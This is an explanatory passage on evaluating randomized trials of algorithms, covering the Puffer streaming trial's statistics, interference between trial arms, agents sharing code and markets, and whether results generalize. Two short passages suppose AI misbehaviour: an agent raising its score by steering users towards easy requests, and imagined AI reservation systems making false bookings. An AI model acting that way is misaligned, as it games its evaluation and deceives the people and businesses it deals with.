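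### Blinding and simultaneous arms

Puffer's viewers did not know which algorithm was choosing their picture quality. Viewers who know it is a new AI system may be more forgiving of stalls, or may look out for them, and so may stay for more or less time. Puffer recorded stalls automatically, so blinding probably mattered less for the stall ratio than for viewing time.

Even if viewers are blinded, analysts who know which algorithm each arm used may choose exclusions that favour their own. A simple precaution is to label the arms only as A to E until the analysts have fixed the exclusion rules.

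The arms also have to run at the same time. StanfordSNR's *puffer-statistics*, the trial's analysis software, averages only over days when every algorithm in the comparison was running, because network and television conditions change. Popular broadcasts such as the Super Bowl raised Puffer's load more than twentyfold, so the comparison could be misleading if one arm ran mostly on busy days.

| | Ordinary days | Busy days | Overall stall ratio |
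|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.10% over 900 hours | 0.30% over 100 hours | 0.12% |
| New | 0.09% over 100 hours | 0.27% over 900 hours | 0.25% |

New stalls 10% less than Old on both kinds of day, but its overall stall ratio is twice as high.

### From assignment to analysis

Yan and colleagues followed the medical reporting standard CONSORT and published a diagram that accounts for every session in the trial. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which has 30 items and a similar diagram. Its additions include reporting who is in each analysis and how the analysis handles missing data.

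Puffer randomly assigned 314,577 sessions containing 1.9 million streams. The team first excluded 69,941 of these sessions. The excluded streams included about 103,000 that used CUBIC, which paces data differently from the method used in the main comparison, and about 334,000 that used experimental algorithms available for only part of the trial. These exclusions depended only on the random assignment, so they should not bias the comparison among the remaining five algorithms.

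| Algorithm | Sessions | Streams | Played under 4 seconds | Other exclusions | Streams analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 49,960 | 303,250 | 170,180 | 449 | 132,621 |
| MPC-HM | 49,084 | 294,541 | 165,603 | 583 | 128,355 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 48,519 | 293,323 | 166,487 | 305 | 126,531 |
| Pensieve | 47,819 | 283,683 | 158,474 | 405 | 124,804 |
| BBA | 49,254 | 292,253 | 167,009 | 366 | 124,878 |

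The four-second rule is riskier because impatient viewers might leave when an algorithm is slow to start, and the rule would then remove them from that algorithm's results. This probably made little difference on Puffer, because the algorithms had nearly the same startup delay, about 0.43 seconds, and the short streams made up only about 1% of the viewing time, too little to affect the stall ratio much.

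Most of the other exclusions were 1,835 streams that never began to play. A video that doesn't start is arguably worse than one that stalls, but the stall ratio doesn't count it. The team also excluded 272 streams that stalled because the viewer's device decoded video too slowly, and one that sent contradictory data. It kept about 18,000 streams that lost contact with the server, counting them up to that point.

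*Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends analysing everyone who reached the point just before the assigned versions took effect. On Puffer, that would mean everyone who requested a stream. A tester who wants to exclude short streams can report the results with and without them.

Subgroups can cause a similar problem. The team analysed streams with an average throughput below 6 Mbps separately, but an algorithm's choice of chunk size affects throughput, so the "slow" streams in two arms may come from slightly different kinds of connection. Classifying connections by something known before assignment, such as their speed in earlier sessions, would be safer.

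### Checking the size of the arms

A sample ratio mismatch is a difference between the planned and actual sizes of the arms that is too large to be chance. Possible causes include faulty assignment and lost data, according to *How to Measure Your App* (2020). A standard test adds up

(actual sessions − expected sessions)² ÷ expected sessions

over all the arms. If Puffer meant to give each algorithm an equal share, the expected number was 48,927 sessions. Fugu had 1,033 more and Pensieve had 1,108 fewer. The total for the five arms is 53, while chance alone would produce a total above 18.5 only about once in 1,000 trials.

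So either the planned shares were unequal or something went wrong with the assignment or the records. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) notes that a surprising count usually indicates an implementation error. The first version of the Puffer paper, *Continual learning improves Internet video streaming* (2019), describes one possible cause. Yan, Ayers and colleagues relied on the Linux operating system to spread connections among the algorithms, but they did not think this randomization was perfect and worried that the choice of algorithm might be related to a connection's delay or internet address.

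An uneven split does no harm if it is unrelated to the viewers' connections. But so few streams stall that losing the worst 2% of sessions could matter a great deal, even though a mismatch of about 2% is small beside the 41% difference in stalling between Fugu and MPC-HM. Comparing the arms' delays at the start of each connection, before any video arrives, would help rule out such a loss.

### Heavy tails

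In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare extreme values contribute much of the total. In Puffer's main analysis, only 24,328 streams (4%) had any stalls. Together they were frozen for 7.9 days out of 13.1 years of video, an average of 28 seconds each. Viewing times were also very uneven.

One viewer can therefore change the result of a small trial a lot. Suppose an arm has 20 days of video and a stall ratio of 0.15%, which is 43 minutes of stalling. If one more viewer's video stalls for 20 minutes, the ratio rises to 0.22%.

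Even with at least 2.5 years of video per algorithm, Puffer's 95% intervals for the stall ratio ranged from ±13% to ±21% of the estimate. A margin of ±15% on a stall ratio of 0.17% gives an interval from about 0.14% to 0.20%.

### How the bootstrap estimates uncertainty

Yan's team calculated these intervals with the bootstrap, which uses the observed data to simulate many repetitions of the trial. The basic method has four steps:

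1. Take all the streams in one arm and draw the same number from them at random. Put each stream back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Divide the total stall time in this new sample by its total watch time.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.
4. Sort the resulting stall ratios and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

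Suppose an arm has only ten streams of 10 minutes each, and one of them stalls for a minute, so the stall ratio is 1%. If we repeatedly draw ten streams from this set with replacement, about 35% of the new samples leave out the stalled stream and have a ratio of zero, while others include it two or three times. The resulting confidence interval runs from 0% to 3%, so ten streams are far too few to be useful.

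Puffer's version draws a watch time from a fixed list shared by all the algorithms, then a stall ratio from the algorithm's own streams of similar length. Sharing the list should reduce the noise from one algorithm happening to get more long sessions than another, but it would also hide part of an algorithm's real effect if the algorithm changed how long people watched.

The team simulated individual streams even though Puffer had assigned whole sessions. Streams in a session are similar, so the published intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. With the design effect of 1.32 from the earlier example, they should be about 15% wider. Drawing whole sessions in the first step would correct this.

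The delta method is a faster alternative that many companies use. For a stall ratio R, it estimates

variance of R ≈ average of (Sᵢ − R × Nᵢ)² ÷ (k × N̄²),

where Sᵢ is the stall time in session i, Nᵢ is its watch time, k is the number of sessions and N̄ is their average watch time. It uses totals for each session, so it allows for similar streams within one.

Streams can also be similar because they show the same programme. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) shows that such shared effects add less noise when each item appears about equally often in both arms. Puffer's assignment was random and its arms ran at the same time, so each football match or talk show should have been spread fairly evenly across them.

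None of these methods can account for an event that didn't happen during the trial. If an hour-long freeze happens once a year, a one-week trial will probably not contain one, and if it doesn't, a bootstrap of that week's data can't produce one.

### How much data is enough

Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2 stream-years of data to reliably distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. A stream-year is a year of video, added up across all viewers. Puffer collected about 60 stream-days per day, or 12 for each of five arms. At that rate, 2 stream-years would take about a month to collect if the estimate covers both algorithms together, or two months if it applies to each.

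Chance error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so detecting a difference one third as large takes nine times as much data. Detecting a 5% difference would therefore take 9 to 18 months.

These estimates are probably too optimistic. In slides about the trial, Yan and colleagues say that a difference of 20%, not 15%, requires 2 years of video per algorithm. They also call this the data needed for "20% precision", which is not the same as a good chance of detecting a 20% difference. If each of two stall ratios has a margin of ±15%, the margin on the difference between them is about √2 × 15%, or 21%, so a true difference of 15% would usually be too small to detect.

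A tester can include the chance of detection in the calculation:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × c² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of stream-years per arm and d is the relative difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. The term c is the relative standard error of an arm's stall ratio after one stream-year. Puffer's margin of about ±15% after 2.6 stream-years implies that c is about 0.12.

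| True difference in stalling | Data per arm | Time with five arms | Time with two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 stream-years | 3 months | 1 month |
| 20% | 6 stream-years | 6 months | 2.5 months |
| 15% | 11 stream-years | 11 months | 4 months |
| 5% | 96 stream-years | 8 years | 3 years |

By this rough calculation, Puffer's trial was large enough to detect the difference between Fugu and MPC-HM, but not the 11% difference between Pensieve and BBA. Dropping weak candidates early would have helped, since each arm gets data 2.5 times as fast when there are two arms instead of five.

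Yan and colleagues believe that YouTube streams more than 60 million videos at any moment, about a million times Puffer's load. YouTube could collect enough data for the last row of the table in a couple of minutes, though a sensible trial would still cover whole weeks. For a company that large, faulty assignment or a bad exclusion rule is a greater danger than chance.

The tester should also decide in advance when to stop. Puffer publishes new results every day. Someone who checked them daily and stopped as soon as a favourite was significantly ahead would declare far more false wins than the 5% that the calculation allows. Ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a single look at the data, though there are statistical methods for repeated checks.

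### The nine-day result

The first version of the Puffer paper, from June 2019, covered 19 to 28 January of that year. It reported that Fugu stalled 5 to 13 times less than the other algorithms.

| Algorithm | Stall ratio over nine days | Stall ratio over eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| RobustMPC | 0.29% | 0.12% |
| BBA | 0.34% | 0.19% |
| Pensieve | 0.52% | 0.17% |
| MPC | 0.81% | 0.22% |

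In the longer trial, the other algorithms stalled between 0.9 and 1.7 times as much as Fugu. Fugu's stall ratio doubled, while those of all the others fell. This usually happens when an early result depends heavily on luck, because the apparent winner was probably lucky and the losers unlucky.

The nine-day comparison used 3,470 hours of video from seven versions of the algorithms, including two extra copies of Fugu. If each version had an equal share, Fugu's stall ratio was based on only about 18 minutes of frozen video. Scaling Puffer's later margins of error to a sample of this size gives about ±100%.

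Yan and colleagues nevertheless described the gains as statistically significant. A short trial that happens to have few long freezes can produce a low stall ratio and a confidence interval that is too narrow. The team did warn that the result might not last, because Puffer's audience was growing rapidly and a submission deadline had determined when the analysis ended. Changes in the audience and in Fugu may also explain part of the difference between the two results.

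The nine-day data also seemed to show that continual learning improves streaming, as the paper's title claims. A copy of Fugu trained only once stalled 0.31% of the time, about five times as much as the version retrained daily. But a later comparison using 10.7 stream-years of video found no benefit from daily retraining over versions several months old.

### Longer viewing as a secondary outcome

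Random assignment makes it reasonable to take Fugu's 5% to 9% longer average viewing time seriously, but there are several reasons for caution.

Fugu's viewers stayed an average of 33.6 ± 0.9 minutes, and BBA's stayed 32.1 ± 0.8. By a rough calculation, identical algorithms would produce a difference at least this large about 1.5% of the time. But Fugu was compared with four other algorithms, and correcting for four comparisons raises the figure to about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The evidence that Fugu's viewers stayed longer than MPC-HM's is much stronger.

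The estimate also shrank as the data grew. A September 2019 draft, based on 8.5 stream-years of video, estimated the increase at 10% to 20%.

Time on the player is also an ambiguous measure. Reloading the page ends a session, so an algorithm that causes fewer reloads will have longer sessions even if people watch no more television. The whole increase came from sessions longer than three hours, and some of those may have been left playing with nobody watching. The team could test the effect properly in a new trial that assigns algorithms to viewers instead of sessions and uses total viewing time per person as its main measure.

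### Publishing the data and code

Anyone can download Puffer's anonymized records and run StanfordSNR's programs on them. The stall ratios may differ slightly between runs because the calculation uses random sampling.

Sharing code matters because analysis programs can contain mistakes. In the September draft, the intervals for the stall ratio were ±10% to ±17%, with 1.75 years of data per algorithm. The final paper had at least 2.5 years per algorithm, which should have narrowed them to about ±8% to ±14%, but they widened to between ±13% and ±21%. New extreme stalls or corrections to the analysis could explain this. According to the final paper, Emily Marx, who joined the project after its original submission, found and fixed bugs in the analysis tools.

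### A checklist for reported trials

| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Main measure | The team chose it after seeing the results, or gives no reason for changing it |
| Unit of assignment | Chance assigned sessions or people, but the analysis treats every stream or task as independent |
| Timing | One arm ran on different days from another |
| Size of the arms | The counts differ from the planned shares by more than chance would explain |
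| Blinding | Users knew which version they had, and the main measure depends on their opinions or patience |
| Exclusions | A rule uses something that happened after the versions took effect, and there are no results without it |
| Rare events | The trial has many hours of data but only a few minutes of stalling, or a handful of failures |
| Uncertainty | The margin on the difference between the arms is missing, or is larger than the smallest difference that matters |
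| Length | A deadline or a favourable result determined when the trial ended |
| Secondary outcomes | The headline result is one of many comparisons, and no later trial has repeated it |
| Competing versions | The team tuned its own version carefully and used a rival's default settings |
| Data and code | Outsiders can't rerun the analysis |

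## When the trial's groups affect each other

A trial can meet every condition in that checklist and still wrongly predict how a version will perform in full deployment. Randomization makes the arms comparable, but it doesn't stop one from affecting the other. If both arms use the same network link, a version that takes more of the capacity leaves less for the other. Interference is any effect of one unit's assigned version on the outcomes of other units in the trial.

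Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, use three quantities to describe the problem. Let p be the share of units that get the new version. μT(p) is the average outcome of those units (T for treatment), and μC(p) is the average outcome of the units that keep the old version (C for control).

- The effect at allocation p is τ(p) = μT(p) − μC(p).
- The total treatment effect is μT(1) − μC(0), the average if everyone gets the new version minus the average if everyone keeps the old one.
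- The spillover is μC(p) − μC(0), the change that the new version causes for those who don't have it.

An ordinary trial estimates τ(p), but the decision to deploy usually depends on the total treatment effect. The two are equal if no unit's outcome depends on the treatment other units receive.

Suppose ten applications share a 10 Gbit/s link, and the link divides its capacity equally among connections. The old version of the application opens one connection and the new version opens two. If one application switches to the new version, there are 11 connections of 0.91 Gbit/s each, and that application gets two of them.

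| Applications with the new version | Each of these gets | Each of the others gets | τ(p) | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.00 Gbit/s | | |
| 1 | 1.82 Gbit/s | 0.91 Gbit/s | +0.91 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 1.33 Gbit/s | 0.67 Gbit/s | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 1.05 Gbit/s | 0.53 Gbit/s | +0.53 | −0.47 |
| 10 | 1.00 Gbit/s | | | |

Every trial in the table shows the new version doubling throughput, but the total treatment effect is zero. The missing parts appear when the total effect is written out:

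total treatment effect = τ(p) + spillover + (μT(1) − μT(p)).

When one application has switched, this is 0.91 − 0.09 − 0.82 = 0. The last term, 0.82, is the advantage the first application loses once all the others have switched too.

### Three lab tests

Spang and colleagues ran this test on a real 10 Gbit/s link. Whenever only some of the ten applications had switched to two connections, those that switched got twice the throughput of the others. When all ten switched, they got no more than before. With nine switched, the remaining application lost 25% of its throughput rather than the 47% in the idealized table, so real connections did not share the link exactly equally.

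Full deployment, with everyone using two connections, also tripled the share of data that had to be resent. No mixed test revealed this increase, because in each one the share was the same for both groups.

The team's second test was of pacing, which spreads packets out instead of sending them in bursts. In every mix of paced and unpaced connections, the paced ones got half the throughput of the others and had no fewer retransmissions. When all ten connections used pacing, throughput was the same as without it and retransmissions fell sharply. An engineer relying on an ordinary trial, where only some connections are paced, would have wrongly rejected pacing.

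The third test compared two widely used congestion controllers, Cubic and BBR. The new controller appeared to deliver 150% higher throughput when a few connections used it and 75% lower throughput when most did. Throughput was the same whether all ten connections used Cubic or all ten used BBR. A trial that switched 10% of connections to the other controller would have favoured BBR on a network that ran Cubic, and Cubic on a network that ran BBR.

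These are long transfers between two servers, so they prove that the bias can occur but not how large it is on the internet.

### Netflix's two congested links

Netflix capped its video bitrates in 2020, when the pandemic increased internet traffic. Its traffic fell by 25% in many countries, and congestion eased for some internet providers. Yet in an ordinary randomized test on a very congested network, capped sessions had 5% lower throughput and 5% higher delay than uncapped ones. Without the wider rollout, the team might have dismissed capping as useless.

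The team investigated what had happened at a site where two identical groups of Netflix servers connected to the same internet provider through separate 100 Gbit/s links. Both links were regularly congested at peak hours. During a baseline week of more than five million sessions, throughput and round-trip time did not differ significantly between the two links.

The team then capped 95% of sessions on link 1 and 5% on link 2 for five days, covering about 14 million sessions. Each link hosted an ordinary trial, and comparing the links approximated the total treatment effect. In slides about the experiment, Spang and colleagues give the averages relative to uncapped sessions on link 2. The round-trip time is the lowest measured in each session, so it rises when a queue persists on the link.

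| Sessions | Throughput | Round-trip time |
|---|---|---|
| Link 2, uncapped (95% of the link) | 100 | 100 |
| Link 2, capped (5%) | 96 | 112 |
| Link 1, capped (95%) | 112 | 76 |
| Link 1, uncapped (5%) | 117 | 71 |

Link 1, where most traffic was capped, had 12% higher throughput and 24% shorter round-trip times than the other link, where most traffic was uncapped. It also became congested later and recovered earlier. Yet comparing capped and uncapped sessions within either link makes capping seem to worsen both throughput and round-trip time. Link 1's few uncapped sessions benefited too, so the comparison within that link could not detect the improvement. The slightly lower throughput of capped sessions may be due to their smaller chunks.

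Raising the treated share to 95% did not correct the ordinary trial. The trial on link 1 was as misleading about throughput as the one on link 2, because the two groups shared a link in both trials.

Capping lowered the average video bitrate by 33%, and both ordinary trials came close to that figure because most of the reduction came directly from the cap. Even a biased estimate can lead to the right decision, which is the subject of *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024). For stalls, all the estimates favoured capping. The ordinary trials found a 15% reduction, and the comparison between links found 18%. But link 1 normally had more stalls than link 2, so the team thinks the true reduction was probably 20% to 30%.

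This is strong evidence that interference can reverse a result at scale, but it comes from one pair of links chosen for their heavy congestion. Netflix has thousands of such links and only these two were suitable, so the typical size of the bias is unknown.

Spang and colleagues also say that they don't know how interference affected earlier published trials, including Puffer's. Interference was probably a minor problem in Puffer's trial, because it averaged about 60 viewers at a time and few of them are likely to have shared a bottleneck. The risk is greater in a trial on a service as large as Facebook's.

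### Interference through shared training data

Learned agents can also affect each other through their training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines trials of recommendation algorithms that keep learning while the trial runs. If the groups share data, each algorithm learns partly from the other's choices, so the trial does not measure how either would perform if it served everyone.

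The groups in Puffer's trial affected each other, because Fugu learned from chunks that all the algorithms had sent. After full deployment, it would have learned only from its own, less varied choices. The risk that this would make Fugu perform worse was probably small. Versions several months old did as well as the one retrained daily, so a service could keep using a version trained on data from all the algorithms.

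One remedy is to keep the arms' data separate, but each algorithm then learns from less data than it would have after full deployment. Separation is also often impractical.

### Raising the share in steps

Companies usually deploy a new version gradually, and each step provides a new value of p. Spang and colleagues recommend comparing the results across steps. Without interference, τ(p) is the same at every step, the spillover is zero, and μT(p) − μC(0) equals τ(p). At the last step, the tester can estimate the total treatment effect by comparing results at 100% deployment with those at 0%.

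In the ten-application example, τ(p) falls from 0.91 to 0.67 between the first and fifth switch, which shows that the groups affect each other. The relative advantage stays at 100% throughout, so a tester who tracks only percentages would miss this. The old version's users also get less as the new version spreads, which is the clearest warning.

Comparing data from before and after a rollout takes almost no effort, but the two periods cover different dates. Spang and colleagues imitated such a rollout with the Netflix data by using the mostly uncapped link through Thursday and the mostly capped link from Friday. The throughput estimate was biased, apparently because weekends differ from weekdays.

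Gradual deployment also favours versions that look good early. Pacing would have seemed harmful at 5%, 20% and 50% deployment, and most companies would have stopped the rollout long before the benefit became clear.

### Switching the whole system on and off

A switchback experiment randomly assigns each time interval to the new version or the old one. Nearly everyone gets the assigned version during that interval, so the two versions rarely compete. Ride-hailing and delivery companies use this design because their customers share drivers. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes how these companies treat a whole city as a single unit.

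Spang and colleagues imitated a switchback by taking data for Wednesday, Friday and Sunday from the mostly capped link and for the other two days from the mostly uncapped one. The 95% interval for every measure included the estimate from the paired links. However, neither link switched, so they could not test the design's main weakness, carryover, in which sessions and queues from one interval affect the next.

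Longer intervals reduce carryover but leave fewer intervals to compare. Suppose the effects of a switch last 30 minutes and the trial runs for 30 days. One-hour intervals divide the trial into 720 parts, but carryover can affect half of each one. If the intervals last a day, carryover can affect only about 2% of each, but there are only 30 to compare. Analysts often treat each interval as one observation, so even a trial with 14 million sessions may have a small sample. Spang and colleagues suggest starting with one-day intervals for network algorithms.

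A switchback also exposes nearly everyone in the chosen network to an untested version at once. The team therefore recommends ruling out serious faults with an ordinary trial first, then running the switchback on a small, separate part of the network.

### Assigning whole clusters

A tester can instead assign whole groups of units that mainly affect one another, such as all the viewers behind one link. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with a pricing experiment on Airbnb, where one host's price can affect another host's bookings.

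Assigning whole clusters makes the trial less precise, as any large unit of assignment does. If 10,000 viewers belong to 20 networks of 500 and their outcomes have an intracluster correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26. The trial is then about as informative as one with 385 independent viewers. Clusters also have to be nearly self-contained, because viewers in different clusters who share a bottleneck still interfere with each other.

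Even a perfect estimate of the total treatment effect covers only the tester's own traffic. If one company switches all its applications to two connections each, its throughput may rise at the expense of other companies on the same links.

### Correcting for a queue with a model

A tester who understands how the units affect each other may be able to calculate the total effect from an ordinary trial. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for a service with one queue. Customers see the price and the queue's length, then decide whether to join. A higher price deters some of them, but the shorter queue makes later customers more likely to join.

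The simplest case is a desk that serves one customer at a time, where anyone who finds it busy leaves. Suppose the desk is free half the time, and a small price rise cuts the number who join when it is free by 10%. A trial that gives each arriving customer a random price would find 10% fewer sales at the higher price. But if everyone paid that price, the desk would be free more often, and sales would fall by only about 5%. In this special case, the correction is

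total effect = effect on customers who find the desk free × share of time it is free = 10% × 50% = 5%.

The full method makes a similar calculation for every queue length. For each length k, it measures how the price changes the rate of joining, then weights that change by the share of time the queue is longer than k. This needs only small random price changes for individual customers and a record of the queue, so the tester doesn't have to choose a switchback interval in advance. The method can also analyse a switchback and, with enough data, its estimates are at least as precise as those from the usual comparison of intervals, and usually more precise.

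These results come from theory and simulation. They depend on the queue behaving as the model describes, and they concern small changes to something like a price. Replacing one agent with another could change how long each customer takes to serve, which the basic model holds fixed.

### AI agents that share code, staff and markets

AI agents can interfere with each other when they share a limited resource or change the same thing. For example, if one customer service agent refers more cases to human staff, customers in both arms of the trial wait longer. The trial may then show equal waits even if full deployment would overwhelm the staff.

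In software development, the shared resource is the code. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two agents that work on a shop's prices without seeing each other's changes. One adds a cache of prices for quick access. The other adds a bulk update that changes the database but not the cache. Each change works alone, and the two merge without a conflict in the text. But after a price falls from 100 to 80, the combined program still returns the cached 100.

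The team measured such failures by running the same tests on each change alone and on the two together. In tasks built around 12 real functions from Django, a popular web framework, one change was scripted and GPT-5.5 wrote the other. The combined changes failed the tests in 105 of 108 runs. Giving the agent an accurate message about the scripted change prevented 82% of the failures.

These tasks were designed to cause failures. On 417 pairs of real changes that Django's developers had already reviewed, only one of 834 runs failed. That figure may understate the problem, because developers could have fixed clashes during review. Neither result estimates how often deployed agents break each other's code. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) says there is a critical gap in research on agents working simultaneously on shared code.

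A small trial would give little warning of clashes between agents. If 20 tasks run at once and each has a 5% chance of going to an agent, an average of about 0.5 pairs of agent tasks could clash. After full deployment, 190 pairs could. Human developers also break each other's code, so the total effect depends on whether agents coordinate worse than the people they replace. Xia and colleagues did not compare how well the two coordinate.

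In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two markets, everyone had the stronger model, Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person randomly got either Opus or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer.

The figures show why a trial in a mixed market can mislead, though Anthropic did not present this as a study of interference. When an Opus seller gets a higher price, the buyer pays more. If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, the seller and buyer effects on price would nearly cancel, and prices would rise by about $0.23. The price advantage a person gains in the mixed market would mostly disappear.

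Opus users in the mixed markets also completed about two more deals each. These could be extra trades or trades that Haiku users would otherwise have made. Anthropic did not run an all-Haiku market, which would have helped to settle this by providing the missing μC(0).

### People and competitors who adapt

Even if a trial's arms never affect each other, its results can mislead a tester when users bring harder jobs to a better agent. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which an old and a new model each have 100 users, who all start by asking for a routine email. Both models write a usable email 90% of the time, but the new model's emails are excellent far more often. Users who receive an excellent email ask for a difficult one next, those who receive an ordinary usable one ask for another routine email, and the rest leave.

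| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests | 80 routine, 10 difficult | 10 routine, 80 difficult |
| Success on second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good at both tasks, but in the trial it scores 11.1 points lower on the second request. Li separates this difference into two parts. On the old model's mix of requests, the new model would gain 40 points on the one ninth that are difficult, or 4.4 points overall. But seven ninths of its requests have moved from routine to difficult. It succeeds 20 points less often on difficult requests, so this shift lowers its overall success rate by 15.6 points.

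Replayed conversations would measure only the 4.4-point gain, while the live trial correctly measures the 11.1-point loss. Neither number is enough to choose a model. The tester should report success for each kind of task and how the mix of tasks changed. Otherwise, an agent could raise its score by steering users towards easy requests.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that deploying an agent changes its environment, because people, institutions and other algorithms respond to its policy. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning omits this change by treating the chance of reaching each next state, given the current state and the agent's action, as unaffected by deployment. In the paper's imagined example, competing AI reservation systems make false bookings to secure tables, restaurants' systems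 respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables.

They argue for this, and for the further claim that agents which exploit past patterns more aggressively make those patterns disappear faster, but they measured neither. Adaptation can also help, as when people learn which jobs an agent does well.

Some of the best evidence that an algorithm's effects depend on other algorithms comes from petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In Assad's working paper on the subject, profit margins in markets with two stations did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did.

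The stations chose whether to adopt the software, and the researchers had to infer when they did from changes in their pricing. To reduce the resulting bias, they used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters. The evidence is therefore weaker than a randomized trial's, and the software was not a language model. But if the estimates are right, a trial that gave the software to one station in each market would have found no effect on margins. A daily switchback might also have missed the effect if the programs needed more than a day to respond to each other. A better trial would assign whole local markets and run long enough for competitors to adjust.

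## Judging whether a trial's result holds elsewhere and later

A trial's result may hold only for the place and the months in which it ran, even if the trial was large, well run and free of interference. Yan and colleagues raised this doubt about their own Puffer trial. A single server in a university data centre sent the video to viewers across the United States, whereas a commercial service usually sends it from a server near the viewer. The team did not know whether Fugu would work from another location, or whether a new Fugu trained on that location's data would do as well.

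The viewers of Stanford University's *Puffer* also chose to take part, in response to advertisements, press coverage or payment. The site, which still offered free television in August 2026, doesn't work on iPhones or iPads or in the Safari browser. Random assignment can't correct for either kind of selection, because it makes the trial's groups comparable only with each other.

### Puffer's best algorithms on four other servers

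In *Into the Wild*, Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) tested four of Puffer's algorithms elsewhere. They adapted Puffer's server software to run on rented cloud computers and ran the adapted version, ABR-Arena, in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai between February and June 2025. They paid 11,156 viewers from 93 countries, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The measurements cost about $500.

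ABR-Arena randomly assigned each session to BBA, Maguro, Unagi or the version of Fugu trained in February 2019. Maguro and Unagi, the two versions of the simulator-trained agent Gelato, have the best results on Puffer. ABR-Arena collected 510 hours of streaming and compared them with 23,236 hours from Puffer in March 2025.

The algorithms stalled more on the new servers than on Puffer, and their ranking changed. Maguro and Unagi had stall ratios nearly four times Fugu's (276.8% and 264.8% higher), although in Puffer's 2022–23 data Maguro had stalled 78% less than the same version of Fugu. BBA came last on Puffer but stalled about as little as Fugu on the new servers, though its picture quality was lower.

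Video from Maguro and Unagi froze for more than 3% of the time in São Paulo, the hardest site. Fugu also did worse in São Paulo than in Ohio, with a stall ratio 86.4% higher and picture quality 0.14 dB lower. But the variance in stall ratio between sites was about ten times as high for Maguro and Unagi as for Fugu.

### How much of the reversal to believe

The study uses random assignment and Puffer's own software, and it reports each site separately with margins of error. Its main weakness is that some sites have little data. The last two columns here are estimates that assume equal shares for the four algorithms and the average session length of 2 minutes 45 seconds.

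| Server | Hours of video | Hours per algorithm | Sessions per algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 302 | 76 | 1,650 |
| Ohio | 95 | 24 | 520 |
| São Paulo | 93 | 23 | 510 |
| Mumbai | 20 | 5 | 110 |

If one session in ten stalled in Mumbai, each algorithm's stall ratio there would depend on about 11 sessions, which is too few to rank the algorithms. Maguro did worse in Ohio than in Zurich, while Unagi did better in Ohio. With about 500 sessions per algorithm in Ohio, that difference could easily be due to chance.

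The short sessions may matter more than the locations. A player starts with an empty buffer, so the first few requests are risky. The first 15 seconds make up 9% of an ABR-Arena session but less than 1% of a typical 32-minute Puffer session. Fugu can read TCP's statistics about the connection before it sends any video, and BBA starts at a low bitrate when the buffer is empty. Maguro and Unagi have neither safeguard, so they might look bad in any test with very short sessions, even one in California.

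Anyone could check this with Puffer's public records by recalculating the stall ratios from only the first 165 seconds of each session. If Maguro still beat Fugu, short sessions probably wouldn't explain the reversal. Short sessions can't easily explain why São Paulo was so much harder than the other sites, unless its sessions were even shorter.

Hoffman and colleagues also averaged the stall ratios of individual sessions, whereas Puffer's published figures divide total stall time by total watch time. Suppose one viewer watches for 20 seconds, 10 of them stalled, and another watches for 300 seconds without a stall. The average of the two ratios is 25%, but the pooled ratio is 3.1%. The 3% in São Paulo is therefore not comparable with the 0.13% that Yan's team reported for Fugu. The choice of method could also affect how the algorithms rank if one algorithm's stalls came mostly in short sessions.

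Paying people to watch prevents an algorithm from improving its stall ratio by driving away viewers with poor connections. But paid viewers may sit through freezes that would make ordinary viewers leave, so the test probably includes more time on bad connections than a real service would. Many of the network paths must also have been long, because only four servers reached viewers in 93 countries. The São Paulo result applies to one cloud server and the people it reached, not to Brazilian homes in general.

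The study is still good evidence that an algorithm's lead on Puffer may not carry over to other conditions. A nearly fourfold difference is hard to dismiss, especially as Maguro and Unagi both did badly. The study doesn't establish that geography was the cause, because session lengths, viewers and servers changed too. It also isn't evidence against machine learning in general, since Fugu kept its low stall ratio relative to the others and had better picture quality than BBA.

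### Did Puffer lose its worst-served viewers?

Hoffman and colleagues argue that Puffer's audience has survivorship bias because people who got poor video stopped coming, and the viewers who remain are unusually well served. Their evidence is that Fugu's stall ratio was about 50% lower in February 2025 than in February 2019, although Fugu had not been retrained.

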